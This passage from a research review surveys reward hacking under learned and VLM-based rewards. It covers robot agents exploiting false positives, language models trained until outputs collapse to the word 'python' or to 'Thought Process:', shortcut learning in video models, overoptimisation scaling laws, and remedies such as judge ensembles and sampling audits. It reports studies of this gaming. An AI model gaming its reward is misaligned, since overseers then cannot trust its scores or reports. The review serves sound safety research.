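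The Assemble-Nut row helps to explain the failed training run. Before tuning, the VLM accepted few unfinished clips and even fewer finished ones, so the robot had more to gain from leaving the task unfinished. A reward with a low false-positive rate can still be unsafe if the model misses nearly every success.

Some of the tuned instructions describe things that aren't there. One describes a blue stick as red, which apparently matches how the VLM perceives it. Another accepts a mug under a coffee machine only if a small green dot is visible nearby. The dot is probably a marker the simulator draws at the target, which a real kitchen wouldn't have. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction could overfit to its few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

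The tuned instructions still raised success rates on four Meta-World tasks by up to 40% over the other VLM rewards, although policies trained on the simulator's own reward usually did better. With a tuned instruction, a physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written success test. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the untuned instruction.

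A reward model that recognises success in one setting can be of little use in another. RoboReward 8B, which ranked first on its own benchmark of robot videos, produced no consistent success on the Meta-World tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that its training on real robots may not transfer well to the simulator.

### When most rewards are mistakes

As with graders for hard language-model tasks, false positives do the most damage when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a robot attempts the can task 1,000 times and succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the VLM judges each attempt once with the error rates it had before tuning. All 50 successes earn a reward, but so do 26.1% of the 950 failures, or about 248. Only 17% of the 298 rewards are therefore for successes. With the error rates after tuning, the VLM rewards about 34 of the 50 successes and none of the failures.

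This is only an illustration, because the rates come from clips of good demonstrations. A failed attempt can look different from an unfinished demonstration, and may be easier or harder to judge.

If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, even a judge that recognises every success must accept fewer than about 5.3% of failures for most of its rewards to go to real successes. The automatic evaluator in *PROVE* accepts 5.8% of failures, so it would narrowly miss this threshold.

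### Why CLIP rewards worked in 2023

Baumli and colleagues also trained agents only on a VLM's output and saw no reward hacking within their training budget. Their VLM, CLIP, was much older than Qwen3-VL, so progress in VLMs doesn't explain the difference, but several features of their experiments might.

CLIP compared the goal with a list of alternatives, whereas Qwen3-VL judged a single instruction on its own. The 2023 episodes also ended at the first reward, so an agent couldn't collect the same false reward repeatedly. In the Assemble-Nut run, the VLM could reward the robot at every step.

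The goals were probably also easier to judge. An open app fills the screen, whereas a nut held just above a peg looks much like a nut on the peg. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

### Errors an agent can learn to cause

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards that train language models. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If errors are random, they weaken the learning signal by a factor of

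J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The agent should still learn as long as J is above 0, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models tolerate fewer flipped rewards, and one collapsed at 30%.

An error that the agent can cause at will is far more dangerous. When a verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. An error that occurred only half the time its trigger was present did not cause this damage, because the trigger gave the agent too small an advantage. In another experiment, a language model judge tended to approve openings typical of careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

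Random error alone does not explain the results in the can task. Tuning lowered J from 0.74 to 0.69, so if the errors were random, the original instruction should have given a slightly stronger signal. Yet the tuned instruction trained a better policy, probably because the robot could learn to cause the original false positives, for instance by lifting the can, whereas it gained nothing from the successes that the tuned instruction missed. For Assemble-Nut, J was slightly negative before tuning, so the formula predicts that training would make the robot worse.

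A reward model's accuracy can also change as the agent improves. One verifier in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, which may be because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on recorded robot episodes tended to predict how well it trained a policy, so testing on recordings is useful. But these tests can't reveal errors in situations that only a trained agent reaches. Gupta and Joshi note that hardly anyone has measured how a verifier's error rates change during training.

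Agents can also adopt a shortcut suddenly. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B by rewarding correct answers to multiple-choice questions about videos. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and checked whether its answers changed. During the first 16 training steps, about 75–78% of answers stayed the same after shuffling. That share then jumped to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps, and a second run produced almost the same curve.

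Xu then penalised correct answers that didn't change when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, but stayed at about 78–88% when it started afterwards. The experiment covers only one model, and an unchanged answer isn't always a shortcut, because some questions don't depend on the order of events. Still, the result suggests that developers should look for shortcuts from the start of training, before the agent's scores look suspicious.

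### Reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They could therefore measure the gold reward throughout optimisation.

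They tracked how far each policy had moved from the original language model using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With d as its square root, the change in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

Choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5. It falls back to zero by d = 5, although the score from the smaller reward model is still rising.

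Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy reached its peak after about the same amount of drift as a smaller one, with a similar gap between the two rewards. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger networks often found exploits that smaller ones missed. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so their result doesn't rule out this effect at other sizes.

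The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods surprisingly well.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement or an immediate decline, rather than a rise followed by a fall. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

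Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on M fitted their experiments well, although these selected among answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

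The full theory uses log(pM) instead of log M, where p reflects how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt. If only one comparison in 1,000 is relevant to a goal, a reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons effectively has 300 for that goal. The achievable gain is then about two-thirds of what it would be if all the data were relevant. For a generalist agent, a large dataset can therefore support much more optimisation on common goals than on rare ones.

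### What larger models don't fix

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether larger agents are less prone to reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to look at an image and a request, then decide whether to help or refuse. They compared three automatic rewards. The first scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The second added a check for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added a keyword check for image details. A much larger Qwen model judged whether each response had earned its reward by hacking.

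| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus keywords about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but the choice of reward mattered at every size. Under the first reward, 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. Under the second, its responses improved on average, but 26.4% were worse. Requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe led to more hacking.

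Checking for image details made hacking more common, because a model could pass the check by mentioning objects without using what the image showed. In a separate chart-reading experiment, Yao and colleagues used a VLM to check whether the answer matched the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That seems plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the checker.

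The rewards in the table are simple rules, so these rates don't show how often agents would hack a good learned reward. The judge could also share blind spots with the models it judged, since they all belong to the same family.

### One mistake across many tasks

A reward model that mistakes holding an object above its target for putting it down could reward an agent for merely holding mugs, plates and books there. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how repeated errors like this affect training in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a system small enough for them to calculate every answer's probability exactly.

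The model had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 shared the same one. The verifier's false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

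This happens because all the problems share the same network. Rewarding 47 as the answer to one problem can make 47 more likely on the others. If the verifier rejects 47 on those problems, training on them lowers its probability again, including on the problem where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts 47 everywhere, training has no such correcting effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a difference.

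Training one agent on many tasks can therefore suppress reward hacking as well as spread it. If a reward model rewards hovering only for one unusual mug, practice with other objects might teach the robot to let go of that mug too. But the robot might learn to hover with every object if the reward model rewards hovering for all of them.

This is still a hypothesis for robots and large language models. The effect also varied with the training settings. In the main experiment with one shared wrong answer, about half of the ten runs ended with less hacking than they started with, but the shared error became much more common at a higher learning rate or with the GRPO algorithm.

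Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted one wrong answer shared across problems and another specific to each problem. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was above 97% in every case, so a developer who looked only at the reward couldn't have told which repair was better.

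Fixing a shared reward model's mistake about hovering could improve hundreds of tasks at once, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

### What the remedies still need

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy can drift from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on drift worked much like stopping training early, and gave no more gold reward for the same amount of drift. A penalty can also preserve mistakes that training would have removed. In Li and colleagues' experiment with separate wrong answers, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The learned reward can keep rising after the true reward has peaked, so finding the best stopping point requires measuring real success. That point may differ between tasks.

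Another option is to combine several reward models, since an agent then has to fool more than one. This works best if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has errors with the same correlation ρ, a simple estimate of the number of independent judges that n of them are worth is

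n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are about as informative as two independent judges. At that correlation, 100 judges would be only as informative as 2.3 independent ones, so adding more of the same kind hardly helps. To find a mistake they all make, a developer needs examples with correct labels.

Demo2Reward gets such labels from demonstrations. At three per task, 1,000 tasks would require 3,000 demonstrations. This is far less work than writing 1,000 shaped rewards, but every task again needs human data. Tuning a prompt is also optimisation, and it can exploit a faulty score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a revised prompt raised a model's score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had learned to copy their wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

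People can instead check a random sample of the episodes that earned a reward. If 83% of the rewards are undeserved, as in the example with 298 rewards, a handful of checks will reveal the problem. But if only 1% come from a new exploit, 30 checks have about a 26% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 300 checks. Even 30 checks for each of 1,000 tasks would mean 30,000 human judgements, and more if developers repeat them during training. In several of Yao and colleagues' experiments, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen since the start of training, so checking those first should find exploits sooner.

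Potential-based shaping gives the strongest guarantee, because a wrong hint can't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko tested it with VLMs that compared pairs of images. Across seven simulated tasks, the VLMs chose correctly in only 48–75% of comparisons. For opening a drawer and opening a door, they did no better than always choosing the image in the same position, but agents still did slightly better than with the sparse reward alone. In a test with every label deliberately reversed, agents learned slowly at first but still learned the task. VLM preferences added as an ordinary reward, without the potential-based formula, interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks.

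In all these experiments, the simulator still rewarded the agent correctly when it finished the task. A household robot would need an equally reliable test for every goal, including goals such as "keep the room tidy" that have no ready-made test.
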